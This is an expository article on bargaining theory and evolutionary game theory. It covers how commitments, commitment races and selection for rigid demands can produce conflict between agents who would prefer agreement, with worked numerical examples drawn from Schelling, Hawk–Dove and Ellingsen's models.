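# Commitment arms races and incompatible commitments as a cause of conflict between cooperative agents

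## Commitment, flexibility and the game of Chicken

In bargaining theory, an agent makes a commitment when it removes or penalises some of its own later options, so that it will hold to a position even when yielding would be better for it. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Committing often wins better terms from a partner who is still free to give ground. But if two parties make incompatible commitments, meaning commitments that no available outcome can satisfy together, neither can yield, and they end up in a fight even though there was an agreement both would have preferred.

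In an early example, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a society in which an offer becomes final once its maker adds the words "cross my heart". Suppose a buyer and a seller there negotiate over a house by post. In Schelling's prices, the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would rather sell it for $16,000 than keep it. The buyer signs a letter offering $16,000, cross my heart, while the seller signs one asking $19,000, cross my heart. Each offer is binding once signed, but neither party learns of the other's until the post arrives, when it is too late for a sale. Both would have preferred a sale at any price between the two offers.

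The buyer and the seller are both cooperative in the sense used here, because each prefers many possible agreements to conflict and does not want to harm the other, though each may still want the larger share. Their situation fits what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) calls a problem of cooperation, in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so.

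### Dividing a prize of 10

In a simple example, two agents have to divide a prize of 10. An agent's payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that agent, and here it is the share the agent gets. If they reach no agreement, each gets its disagreement payoff, which is 0 here.

An agent is either rigid or flexible. A rigid agent makes the same demand, here 7, whomever it meets. (Other authors call it "obstinate", "stubborn" or "committed".) A flexible agent sees the other's position and makes the best reply, the choice with the highest payoff given that position. Against a demand of 7, it accepts the remaining 3, since refusing would bring 0. When two rigid agents meet, their demands add up to 14, and both get 0. Two flexible agents take 5 each.

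That last figure, five each, is an assumption about what two sides would settle on when both can still retreat. As Schelling pointed out, the logic of that situation doesn't determine where in the range they will settle, because at any point at least one of them would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it. The argument requires only that the figure lie between 3 and 7.

Each cell below gives the row agent's payoff first and the column agent's second.

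| | Column agent flexible | Column agent rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent flexible** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Row agent rigid** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The best outcome for each driver is to stay on course while the other swerves (a payoff of 7), followed by both swerving (5), swerving alone (3) and neither swerving (0).

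To predict how such a game might end, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a strategy for each player such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that if everyone believed any other prediction, at least one player would have reason to act differently, and the prediction would fail. In the table, two flexible agents are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to being rigid and get 7 instead of 5. Two rigid agents are not in equilibrium either, because either could switch to being flexible and get 3 instead of 0. The other two cells are equilibria. In each, the rigid agent gets 7 and the flexible agent gets 3, and neither would gain by switching.

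So there are two one-sided equilibria, identical except for who gets the 7, and the payoffs don't determine which one the players will reach. (There is also an equilibrium in which both players choose at random.) Myerson shows how much players can lose from this uncertainty in a closely related game, where two people each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99 or defer, and each loses 1 if both claim it. If both expect the same person to defer, that expectation is in effect a property right, and the other person gets the 99. Without a shared expectation, the symmetric equilibrium has each of them claiming with probability 0.99. They then clash about 98% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of zero.

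### Why giving up options can help

Schelling noticed that a player can pick the equilibrium by binding itself first. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* briefly recounts how the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than the book itself. The 1956 essay states the idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

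Take the house buyer again, this time face to face with the seller. He can announce that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to him and has no reason to believe it. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for this house. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, and he can prove it by showing the bet to the seller, who can then take $16,000 or keep the house.

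The usual illustration of commitment in Chicken, which Khan (2025) calls canonical in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, is a driver who tears off the steering wheel in full view of the other driver. In Schelling's 1956 essay the driver instead speeds up until he cannot stop, which has the same effect. Having fewer options helps the driver, because the other must now either swerve or crash. Schelling compares this with the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which recognises that two parties may lose the ability to prevent an accident at different moments. The bargainer who commits gives up that ability first and leaves the last clear chance to the other side.

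In the later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which includes the essay, Schelling (1980) treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. However, committing first is not like finishing first in a race, because a driver without a steering wheel wins only if the other driver swerves.

Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give a numerical example of the advantage of commitment. Two states in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets −5. Slantchev takes the equilibrium in which both states randomize as the reasonable prediction for a real crisis. Each state then escalates with probability 20%, disaster (both escalating) happens 4% of the time, and each state's average payoff is −0.2. If one state first makes itself unable to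 back down, the other sees this and gives way, and the first state gets 1 instead of −0.2.

Slantchev's example allows only one side to burn its bridges. If both sides can, and neither can see whether the other has, the decision whether to burn them is another game of Chicken, played before the original one. A side gets 1 if it alone burns its bridges and −1 if only the other side does. Each side gets −0.2 if neither does and −5 if both do.

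### What a commitment needs in order to work

Schelling lists three broad ways of committing oneself. An agent can remove the option of backing down, as the speeding driver does. It can irrevocably hand the decision to somebody with different incentives, such as an insurance company that wants to protect its reputation with later claimants. Or it can attach a penalty to backing down, for instance by arranging to look like a coward in public if it does. The penalty must exceed what the agent would gain by yielding. In the prize example, an agent that has demanded 7 and meets another firm demand of 7 can still get 3 by yielding. A penalty of 4 would therefore hold it to its position, but with a penalty of 2 it would still yield, and the penalty would only reduce what it gets.

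A commitment also has to be hard to undo. The seller of the house could point out to the third party that the bet will pay nothing if the house sells for $16,000, and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer. If the third party agrees, the buyer is no longer committed. Schelling concludes that such contracts often only move the negotiation to a different person, and that they bind properly only when that person is hard to reach.

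The other side also has to see the commitment in time and believe it. A commitment is credible if the other side has good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. Khan makes credibility part of the definition of commitment, so a private vow does not count as one, because it changes nobody else's expectations. For the study of conflict, it seems better to treat commitment and credibility separately, since a commitment that nobody else knows about can still cause a crash. Slantchev cites the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically poison the atmosphere after any nuclear explosion on its territory, but has not told the Americans. Disbelief has much the same effect as ignorance. A president may be unable to make a concession that Congress would reject, but a foreign leader used to one-man rule may refuse to believe this and keep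 pushing for it.

Finally, the other side must still be free and able to yield. Schelling describes union officials who want a wage of $2, expect an offer of $1.60, and persuade their members that anything much below $2 would show the negotiators to be incompetent. The officials can then say truthfully that they cannot settle for less. This is a strong position if the company can pay. But if it cannot, or if its managers have made a similar commitment, the union can no longer prevent a strike. Timing alone can cause the same problem. Somebody whom messages cannot reach has an advantage in bargaining, because news of the other party's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. But this helps only if the other party knows he is unreachable before committing.

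### Bluffs, preferences, promises and threats

A bluff is one of several things that people often confuse with a commitment in everyday speech. A bluffer claims to have no choice when he still has one. The buyer who says "$16,000 is my limit" without having made the bet is bluffing. If the bluff works, the result is the same as if he had made the bet. If the seller refuses, the buyer can still pay more, though people may not believe him next time. Two bluffers can therefore still reach a deal where two committed bargainers cannot.

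A commitment also differs from a preference. Both agents in the prize example would like 7, but the flexible one settles for 3. If the buyer moved his business away from the neighbourhood, the house might be worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing by getting it at that price. The bet changes only what it costs him to pay more, not the value of the house to him. Some agents are rigid without having taken any step to become so. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a man who truly is obstinate. The partner still chooses between 3 and 0 whether or not the agent chose to be rigid, so the same table can describe animals that inherit their behaviour and diplomats who plan theirs.

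A promise binds the agent to the other party. Schelling suggests defining it as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release the agent from. The bet on the house would be useless as a promise to the seller, because the seller would release the buyer at once. Promises help when an agreement leaves someone a reason to cheat. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that will let another cross its lane only if the other commits to moving on rather than staying there. They count the ability to make such commitments among the basic capabilities for cooperation, but note that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

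In Schelling's terms, an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action, while a threat fixes a course of reaction. Someone who makes a threat commits to responding to another's action in a way they would rather not when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, whereas telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. Slantchev observes that making a threat burdens a person if the threat fails, while making a promise does so if it succeeds.

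### Earlier, firmer and more demanding

If an agent gains by committing against a flexible partner, each side has a reason to take commitment further, which it can do in three ways. It can commit earlier, so that it is bound before it hears of the other's commitment. A commitment race is a situation in which both parties gain by doing this. It can also make its commitment firmer, with a larger penalty or fewer ways out. Finally, it can demand more than 7, because a flexible partner who accepts 3 rather than nothing will also accept 2 or 1. When each side's commitments push the other's to become earlier, firmer or more demanding, the process is a commitment arms race.

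Committing earlier makes it more likely that both sides are bound before either has seen the other. Firmness matters mostly after a clash, because firmer commitments leave fewer ways out. Schelling notes that two parties stuck in incompatible positions both have an interest in undoing them, but disagree about how, because each way out leads to a different settlement. Larger demands increase the number of pairs that cannot both be met. Two agents who each insist on 5 can both have it, but if one of them moves to 6, they get nothing. An agent that sees the risk of a double commitment may hold back from making its own, depending on how likely it thinks a clash is and what it would lose by waiting.

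The demand game is a standard model of how players choose how much to demand. Two players each name a share of a prize without seeing the other's choice. If the shares add up to no more than the prize, each player receives what they named. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. With a prize of 10 and disagreement payoffs of 0, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium, such as 5 and 5, 7 and 3, or 9 and 1. A player who asked for more would get nothing, and one who asked for less would get less. Demands of 10 and 10 are also an equilibrium, because although both players get 0, neither can do better while the other demands the whole prize.

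Neither player in the demand game can be flexible in the sense used above, because both must commit to a demand before seeing the other's. A flexible agent that meets a demand of 7 takes 3, whereas a player who has already demanded 5, however reasonable that seemed, gets 0. Both players get nothing regardless of how far their demands exceed the prize, whether by 4, as with demands of 7 and 7, or by only 1, as with demands of 6 and 5.

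## Why selection favours rigid agents until they meet each other

Selection here means any process by which behaviour that earns more becomes more common. For example, an animal may inherit a tendency to stand its ground, a trader may copy whoever made the most money last year, and a developer may train a program by keeping whatever behaviour scores best. Selection is probably the simplest explanation of how rigid agents come to exist, because it needs no foresight, and it also limits how common they become.

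### Two types in one population

Suppose that the members of a large population meet in random pairs to divide the prize of 10 from the earlier example. A share x of them are rigid and demand d, a number between 5 and 10, and the rest are flexible. (This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of any real population.)

A rigid agent gets d when its partner is flexible, which happens with probability 1 − x, and nothing when its partner is rigid, so it earns d(1 − x) on average. A flexible agent gets 5 from another flexible agent and 10 − d from a rigid one, so it earns 5(1 − x) + (10 − d)x on average, or 5 + (5 − d)x.

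The first few rigid agents do very well because almost everyone they meet is flexible. With a demand of 7, they earn close to 7 while the others earn close to 5. As rigid agents spread, they meet each other more often and their lead shrinks. For a demand d and a rigid share x, their average payoff exceeds that of flexible agents by d − 5 − 5x, which reaches zero at x = (d − 5)/5. Rigid agents become more common below that share and decline above it, so the mix settles there. Theorists usually describe this movement with the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the type's payoff and the population's average. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues, 2018) gives the equation's general form. Here the rate is x(1 − x)(d − 5 − 5x).

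With a demand of 7, the population settles at 40% rigid agents. Two of them meet in 16% of matches, and the average payoff is 4.2, compared with 5 in an all-flexible population. With a demand of 9, 80% of agents are rigid, two of them meet in 64% of matches, and the average payoff is 1.8.

Once the proportions of rigid and flexible agents stabilise, both types earn 4.2, which is less than anyone earned before rigid agents appeared.

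### Why demands rise

Selection also pushes the rigid agents' demand above 7. A rigid agent that demands more gains against flexible agents and loses nothing against other rigid ones, because both sides already get nothing when they clash. Suppose a newcomer demanding 8 enters the population that has settled at 40% rigid. It meets flexible agents 60% of the time and takes 8 from each, for an average of 4.8, while everybody else averages 4.2. As long as any flexible agents remain, demanding 8 earns more than demanding 7, so the agents demanding 7 die out. The population moves to 60% rigid agents and an average payoff of 3.2. A newcomer demanding 9 can then displace the agents demanding 8 in the same way.

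This ratchet is a commitment arms race in which no agent plans anything. At each stage the average payoff is d(10 − d)/5, which falls towards zero as the demand d approaches the whole prize. At a demand of 9.9, 98% of the population is rigid and the average payoff is about 0.2.

A rigid agent that demands less can't reverse the process. If the other rigid agents demand 9, an agent that always asks for 5 gets it only from the flexible 20%, so it averages 1 while the others average 1.8. An agent that always asks for 1 gets it from everyone, but still averages only 1. Models with a full range of demands allow other outcomes, including a stable equal split.

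### Costlier clashes and the Hawk–Dove game

So far, agents that clash have lost only the prize, but fights, strikes and lawsuits usually cause further losses. If each agent in a clash also loses k, a rigid agent's average falls to d(1 − x) − kx. A flexible agent's average doesn't change, because flexible agents never clash. The two averages are equal when x = (d − 5)/(5 + k), so larger losses from clashes mean fewer rigid agents.

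| Rigid agents' demand | Rigid share, no extra cost | Average payoff, no extra cost | Rigid share, extra cost of 5 | Average payoff, extra cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4.8 | 10% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 40% | 4.2 | 20% | 4.6 |
| 8 | 60% | 3.2 | 30% | 4.1 |
| 9 | 80% | 1.8 | 40% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 2.5 |

Making clashes worse leaves the average agent better off. Each clash wastes the prize of 10 plus another 2k, so the damage per clash is proportional to 5 + k. But the share of matches that end in a clash is x², which is inversely proportional to the square of 5 + k, so the total damage falls as k rises. The average payoff is 5 − (d − 5)²/(5 + k). The ratchet still operates, since a higher demand still beats a lower one, but it now ends at an average payoff of 5k/(5 + k) instead of zero.

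This holds only once the population has adjusted. If the payoff from a clash suddenly falls by 5 in a population where 40% of agents are rigid and demand 7, the average payoff first drops from 4.2 to 3.4. It then rises to 4.6 only as rigid agents become rarer. If a single clash could be catastrophic, the population may not survive long enough to benefit.

With a demand of 10, the model is the same as the Hawk–Dove game, a standard example in evolutionary biology. Two animals meet over a resource worth b. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight, which leaves each with (b − c)/2 on average, where c is the loss from injury. If c is larger than b, the stable share of Hawks is b/c. Kleshnina and colleagues set b to 2 and c to 4, which gives half Hawks and half Doves, as in the last row of the table. If c is smaller than b, Hawks take over completely, because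 even a fight then yields more on average than retreating.

The Hawk–Dove game grew out of the question of why fights between animals of the same species seldom cause serious injury. Biologists often explained this restraint as good for the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory and computer simulations to argue that such "limited war" also benefits the individual animal. Maynard Smith later told Web of Stories that he invented the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when "hawks" and "doves" were popular terms.

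But the amount of restraint that benefits an individual is still less than would be best for everyone. According to *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, total welfare would be highest if the whole population were Doves. The paper also notes that in a stable mix, either some individuals are always Hawks or every individual plays Hawk some of the time.

Kleshnina and colleagues add mistakes to the game, so that an animal that chooses Hawk sometimes behaves like a Dove, and vice versa. In their example, the error rate determines which type survives. At one error rate the Hawks die out, but the remaining Doves behave like Hawks in half of their encounters, the same as the share of Hawks in the game without errors. Counting rigid individuals can therefore be misleading, because a population with none may clash as often as one that is half Hawks.

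### Who meets whom

The results so far depend heavily on each of three assumptions: agents meet at random, a flexible agent recognises a rigid one before replying, and nobody remembers earlier partners.

Suppose first that agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, perhaps because relatives live close together. If 20% of every agent's matches are guaranteed to be with its own type and the rest are random, the share of rigid agents demanding 7 falls from 40% to 15% (with no extra penalty for clashing). Once that guaranteed share reaches about 29%, the rigid agents disappear. Flexible agents could create this sorting themselves if they could choose their partners. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, note that people who make offers prefer partners who reject fewer offers.

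Matching can also be non-random because the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. Suppose that slightly more than 40% of sellers are rigid, again demanding 7. Buyers then do better by being flexible, so flexible buyers spread. That makes rigidity more profitable for sellers, so rigid sellers spread too. In the end all the sellers are rigid and all the buyers are flexible. The sellers take 7 from every sale, which is an unequal division, but nothing is lost to clashes.

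*Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) describes this as a key result of evolutionary game theory, but shows that it depends on agents adjusting so that whichever behaviour has the higher payoff always becomes more common. In the paper's alternative model, some agents decide after observing only a few members of the other population, or the payoffs of a few members of their own. Both populations can then settle into the same mixture of hawkish and dovish behaviour, and bargaining frequently fails. The paper's motivating example is house buyers and sellers. Separate roles can therefore prevent clashes, but not reliably, especially where people know little about how others behave.

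### Recognition, fakes and reputation

Rigidity loses its advantage if flexible agents can't tell whom they are facing. A flexible agent that mistakes a rigid one for another flexible agent asks for 5, and the two demands clash. Suppose flexible agents recognise a rigid partner with probability q. The first rigid agent in a flexible population then earns qd on average, which has to exceed 5 for rigidity to spread. A demand of 7 requires recognition at least 71% of the time, but a demand of 9 requires only 56%. Greedier agents can therefore spread even when they go unrecognised more often, which is another reason selection favours high demands.

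Recognition also gives agents a reason to fake rigidity. An agent that looks rigid but yields when it meets a truly rigid one would get 7 from flexible partners and 3 from rigid ones. In the population with 40% rigid agents, it would average 5.4, well above the 4.2 of the others. As such fakes spread, flexible agents have less reason to believe anyone who looks rigid. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a never-ending struggle between those who make offers, those who are committed and those who fake it. Neither a fully committed population nor one without commitment would be stable.

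There is some evidence that people can recognise genuine commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which participants saw only photographs of others, taken before a bargaining game, and guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. But guessing better than chance is a much weaker result than the 71% needed in the example. That threshold would be lower if being misread did less harm.

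Memory makes recognition easier, because an agent's past behaviour can be evidence of its type. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, agents can give up some of their payoff to find out about recent acts of punishment. Those who always reject unfair offers become known as tough bargainers, and in the long run fair offers prevail. But agents can also exaggerate their toughness to build a reputation. In another experiment that Akdeniz and van Veelen discuss, people held out for more if they knew that future partners would see their record than people whose record stayed hidden. Even the second group turned down some low offers, which suggests that not all of the toughness was meant to impress future partners.

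Selection can sometimes favour punishers even when they cannot be recognised and nobody remembers past encounters. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model*, players form groups at random and meet anonymously within them, yet those willing to punish hostile behaviour can survive. They either dominate the population or vanish from it, whereas players who reward good behaviour survive only alongside selfish ones.

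### Commitments that help, and commitments that only take

Rigid agents do harm in the two-type model, but commitment is not always harmful. Akdeniz and van Veelen compare two games in which one player moves first and the other responds.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say 4 euros, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro because the alternative is 0. A proposer who anticipates this offers 1 euro or less. But if the responder is committed to rejecting anything below 2 euros and the proposer knows it, the proposer does best by offering 2.

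In the trust game, a trustor can keep 3 euros or hand them to a trustee, which doubles them to 6. The trustee then decides how much to return. A trustee who cares only about money would return nothing, so the trustor keeps the 3 euros. If the trustee is bound to return 4, the trustor hands the money over and ends up with 4 instead of 3, while the trustee gets 2 instead of 0.

In both games, commitment benefits the player who makes it because it changes the other player's first move. This raises the total from 3 euros to 6 in the trust game, but in the ultimatum game the total stays at 4 and commitment only moves money from one player to the other.

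Selection favours both kinds of commitment because they raise the committed individual's payoff. Commitment can spread for the same reason even when it lowers the total payoff. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of mafia bosses who destroy businesses that fail to pay enough protection money. The destruction benefits nobody, but a boss who is known to be committed to it collects more.

In their simplest model of the ultimatum game, selection also favours responders with "ever higher demands" if proposers can see which responders are committed and simply maximise their own payoffs. These rising demands cause no clashes, because only responders can commit and every proposer gives way. In the two-type model any agent may be rigid, so when rigid agents do well and spread, they eventually meet each other and clash. Clashes would also occur in a population where both proposers and responders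 could commit.

Some games mix the two kinds of commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an experiment in which one player could invest 60 kronor, which grew to 100, and the other then proposed how to split the money. When the investor could threaten to reject low offers, offers improved and investment increased. Letting the other player promise a fair split worked even better, and those players kept their promises.

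All this assumes that people can be bound to act against their own interest when the time comes. Akdeniz and van Veelen set aside whether this is possible and argue from behaviour. In laboratory experiments, people reject unfair offers, but they reject fewer when a computer made the offer or when the proposer's only alternative was an even worse split. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes would not produce these differences, whereas a disposition that exists to influence proposers should respond to what the proposer could have done. The argument is reasonable but indirect, and rival explanations remain, such as habits carried over from repeated dealings, or social norms that spread because they help whole groups.

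### Punishers who cannot unlearn

Many agents learn their strategy from experience rather than inheriting a fixed one or reasoning one out, and selection can then act on how they learn. *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) simulated a population of agents that could steal from each other and punish thieves. The agents used Q-learning, a common method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings and updates it after each attempt. They reproduced according to the rewards they actually collected, but they learned from a subjective reward, which is how good or bad each action felt to them. This subjective reward is what evolved.

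The agents typically evolved a taste for punishing thieves that was too strong for experience to undo. They also evolved a weak reluctance to steal, so they could quickly learn to steal from victims who did not punish. In an experiment, people behaved similarly.

Selection can make victims stubborn about punishing theft while leaving thieves able to learn. Each act of punishment harms the victim at first and helps only later, if the thief stops. A victim who learns quickly from the immediate harm may give up punishing before the thief gives up stealing, which can teach the thief to carry on. If the victim can't learn this lesson, only the thief can adapt. Learning benefits the thief, who gains by telling punishers from non-punishers and treating them differently.

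Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, studied this tension with evolutionary analysis, further simulations and another experiment. In their account, flexibility helps both thief and victim because opponents differ, but in competitive games it can also lead a learner to make systematically poor choices. Which effect is stronger depends on the game's learning dynamics, so rigidity is not always the better trait, even in a contest where it is often an advantage.

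A flexible thief learns to stop stealing from a resolute victim, just as a flexible agent yields to a rigid one in the table for Chicken. If thieves were as unable to learn as their victims, they would keep stealing, the victims would keep punishing them, and the conflict would keep harming both.

### Moral rules without exceptions

Rigidity can also be an advantage because it closes loopholes. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, ask why people who can judge cases on their merits so often live by rules that allow no exceptions. They imagine two roommates, Alice and Bob. If each cleans whenever they honestly think it is their turn, nobody has to scrub the bathroom while ill. But when Alice says she is overwhelmed with work, Bob can't tell whether it is true. If Alice always cleans on Sundays and Bob on Thursdays, each can tell when the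 other has missed a turn.

In the model, people decide whether to contribute to a shared project, then meet a series of strangers who decide whether to trust them. Contributing is normally a small burden, but sometimes a person is in real hardship, and the burden then outweighs the benefit to everyone else. Observers see who contributed but are unsure of the circumstances. Someone who shirks in normal conditions passes for a hardship case with probability ε.

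People differ in patience, δ, which is how much they value a payoff in the next round relative to one now, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a flexible norm, observers trust people who seem to have had a good excuse for not contributing. Shirking in normal conditions saves the cost of contributing, γ, but has a 1 − ε chance of losing the next stranger's trust, which is worth b. People therefore contribute only if δ is at least γ/((1 − ε)b). Under a rigid norm, observers trust nobody who failed to contribute, whatever the excuse, so the threshold drops to γ/b.

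In their illustrations, Lie-Panis and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and b to 2. If 40% of false excuses succeed, people with a patience of about 0.42 or more contribute under the flexible norm, while everyone from 0.25 up contributes under the rigid norm. Those in between are the opportunists, who contribute only when excuses don't count.

Under the rigid norm, very patient people contribute even in real hardship, when everyone would be better off if they didn't. Lie-Panis and colleagues call this a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. When people are patient and excuses are hard to fake, only the flexible norm can last. As patience falls and faking becomes easier, the flexible norm breaks down, and cooperation survives only under the rigid one. If people are too impatient, cooperation fails under both norms.

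This rigidity differs from a fixed demand for 7. The rule ignores a person's circumstances, but it doesn't claim a larger share for those who enforce it. The observers also don't act against their own interests, because under the rigid norm people who failed to contribute are in fact too unlikely to repay trust. The model covers which norms can last once people follow them. Lie-Panis and colleagues leave to future work how a population would come to follow one norm or the other.

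They do derive testable predictions. Rules should be stricter among strangers than among friends, and stricter where hardship is difficult to verify. They point out that women in late pregnancy often get a seat on public transport, while women in early pregnancy, whose needs are comparable but less visible, rarely do.

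## Selection among stubborn and adaptable bargainers

In the two-type model above, rigid agents raised their demand step by step, and an agent content with half could not stop them. But that model introduced only one new demand at a time, and flexible agents were common from the start. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) allowed every possible demand at once and found that selection could then favour an equal split. In Ellingsen's model, though, clashes persist if the size of the prize is uncertain enough.

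### A prize of known size

Ellingsen calls rigid agents "obstinate" and flexible agents "sophisticated". The population in his model has one rigid strategy for each possible demand, from nothing to the whole prize, and a single flexible strategy. Flexible agents behave as in the two-type model, accepting whatever a rigid partner leaves, even if that is nothing. A rigid agent that demands exactly half is usually called a "fair agent".

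Suppose the prize is 10 and everyone is either fair or flexible. Every match then ends in an equal split, so everyone earns 5. A newcomer that demands more than 5 gets its demand from flexible partners and nothing from fair ones, so its average earnings are its demand multiplied by the flexible share of the population. A newcomer that demands 7 therefore averages more than 5 only if over 71% of the population is flexible. The threshold is 62.5% for a demand of 8 and 50% for a demand of 10. A newcomer that demands less than 5 earns less than everyone else.

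The equal split is therefore safe from every possible demand only if more than half the population is fair. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) restates Ellingsen's result as saying that the stable populations are those in which more than half the agents insist on exactly half and all the others are flexible. "Stable" here means neutrally stable, a fairly weak condition. A few newcomers can't earn more than the agents already there, but they may earn just as much, as a flexible newcomer among fair agents does.

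This is a weakness because a fair agent never does better than a flexible agent would in its place. Both get 5 with fair or flexible partners. Against a demand of 7, the flexible agent gets 3 and the fair agent gets nothing. Against a demand of 3, the flexible agent gets 7 and the fair agent gets 5. Fair agents make greed unprofitable by rejecting what a greedy partner leaves, and flexible agents benefit from this without having to reject anything themselves. So selection can shrink a fair majority but never rebuilds one at the expense of flexible agents.

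Let f be the share of fair agents and r the share of flexible agents, and suppose everyone else is greedy and demands the whole prize. Greedy agents earn 10r. Fair and flexible agents both earn 5(f + r), since neither gets anything from a greedy partner. Greedy agents therefore do better whenever r is larger than f, however many of them there already are. If flexible agents outnumber fair ones even slightly, greed spreads until almost every match fails, whereas greedy agents die out if fair agents outnumber flexible ones.

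### A prize of uncertain size

Ellingsen's second result is the clearest case of selection producing conflict. When the environment is noisy enough, flexible agents survive alongside greedy rigid ones, and some matches end in a clash. The working-paper version, Ellingsen (1995), describes this as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility and summarizes the problem as "flexibility attracts greediness".

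An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The prize is either 8 or 12, with equal probability. A rigid agent has to fix its demand before anyone knows the size of the prize, while a flexible agent waits until the size is known.

Agents with fixed demands now do badly against each other. Two agents who each demand 5 clash and get nothing when the prize is 8. When it is 12, they get 5 each and leave 2 unclaimed, so they average 2.5. A flexible agent that meets one of them gets 3 or 7, an average of 5. Demanding less doesn't keep flexible agents out either. Two agents who each demand 4 always agree and get 4 each, but a flexible agent that meets one of them gets 4 or 8, an average of 6. Whatever fixed demand everybody makes, a flexible newcomer earns more.

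When flexible agents are common, the best demand is 8, because they can always meet it. A demand of 12 succeeds only half the time, for an average of 6. A flexible agent gets 0 or 4 from a partner who demands 8, an average of 2, and averages 5 with another flexible agent. Both types average 3.2 when 60% of the population rigidly demands 8 and 40% is flexible. At that point, 36% of matches are clashes between two rigid agents.

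Those are the same figures as for a demand of 8 and a known prize of 10 in the two-type model, but there a newcomer demanding 9 did better and displaced the others. Here it would fail half the time even with flexible partners and average only 1.8. A newcomer demanding 5 would average 2, and one demanding 4 would average 2.8. No other fixed demand can spread, so the population stays as it is, with more than a third of its matches failing.

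Both types survive because the flexible agents give way to the greedy ones, which sometimes leave them something. A union that fixes its wage claim before anyone knows the year's profits is in roughly the position of the greedy agent. Dawid and Dermietzel, who also have wage bargaining in mind, read the two types as a simplified picture of how firmly each side has committed itself beforehand. They note that unions and managers differ a good deal in how strongly they word their public statements.

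The example is simpler than Ellingsen's model because any uncertainty at all lets flexible agents in, whereas in Ellingsen's model the amount of uncertainty matters. According to Abhimanyu Khan's summary in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* (2018), some perturbation of the prize leaves a stable population of only fair agents, and greedy and flexible agents appear together when the perturbation is large enough.

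The example also depends on rigid agents demanding a fixed amount. If everyone instead insisted on half of whatever the prize turned out to be, they would never clash, provided both sides could observe its size and agreed on what half meant.

### How a fair norm collapses and returns

A stability condition shows whether a population recovers from one small disturbance. Dawid and Dermietzel used simulations to study disturbances that never stop. Their working paper, published in a journal in 2006, follows 100 agents through 50,000 rounds. In each round, the agents meet in random pairs and bargain over a prize of 1, with demands in steps of 0.1. Agents occasionally reconsider their strategies and copy another agent that has been earning well. Each time, there is a 1% chance that the agent adopts a random strategy instead, which the paper calls a mutation.

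If two demands add up to less than the whole prize, the pair splits all of it in proportion to their demands. An agreement therefore always gives the pair an average of 0.5 per agent, so the population's average payoff falls below 0.5 only when some pairs fail to agree.

Dawid and Dermietzel first ran the simulation without the flexible strategy. Nearly all agents soon demanded half and kept doing so under both weak and strong selection, even though rigid agents can in principle settle into many other combinations, such as some demanding 0.7 and others 0.3.

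When the flexible strategy was available, the equal split still emerged, but it didn't last. In the run that the paper describes in most detail, an agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its earnings. Almost all agents were fair until shortly before round 20,000, when a substantial number switched to being flexible. A few flexible agents had appeared through mutation, and some agents briefly demanded only 0.2, which let flexible agents take 0.8 from them. Much of the remaining spread was due to chance, since fair and flexible agents earned almost the same. Nearly every bargain was still an equal split throughout this time, so the change in strategies barely showed in the outcomes.

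Near round 23,000, mutation produced a few agents who demanded the whole prize. They did extremely well because so many of their partners were flexible, and others copied them. Fair and flexible agents soon disappeared, which left the greedy agents with nobody who would give way. Almost every match then ended in disagreement, and the average payoff fell close to zero.

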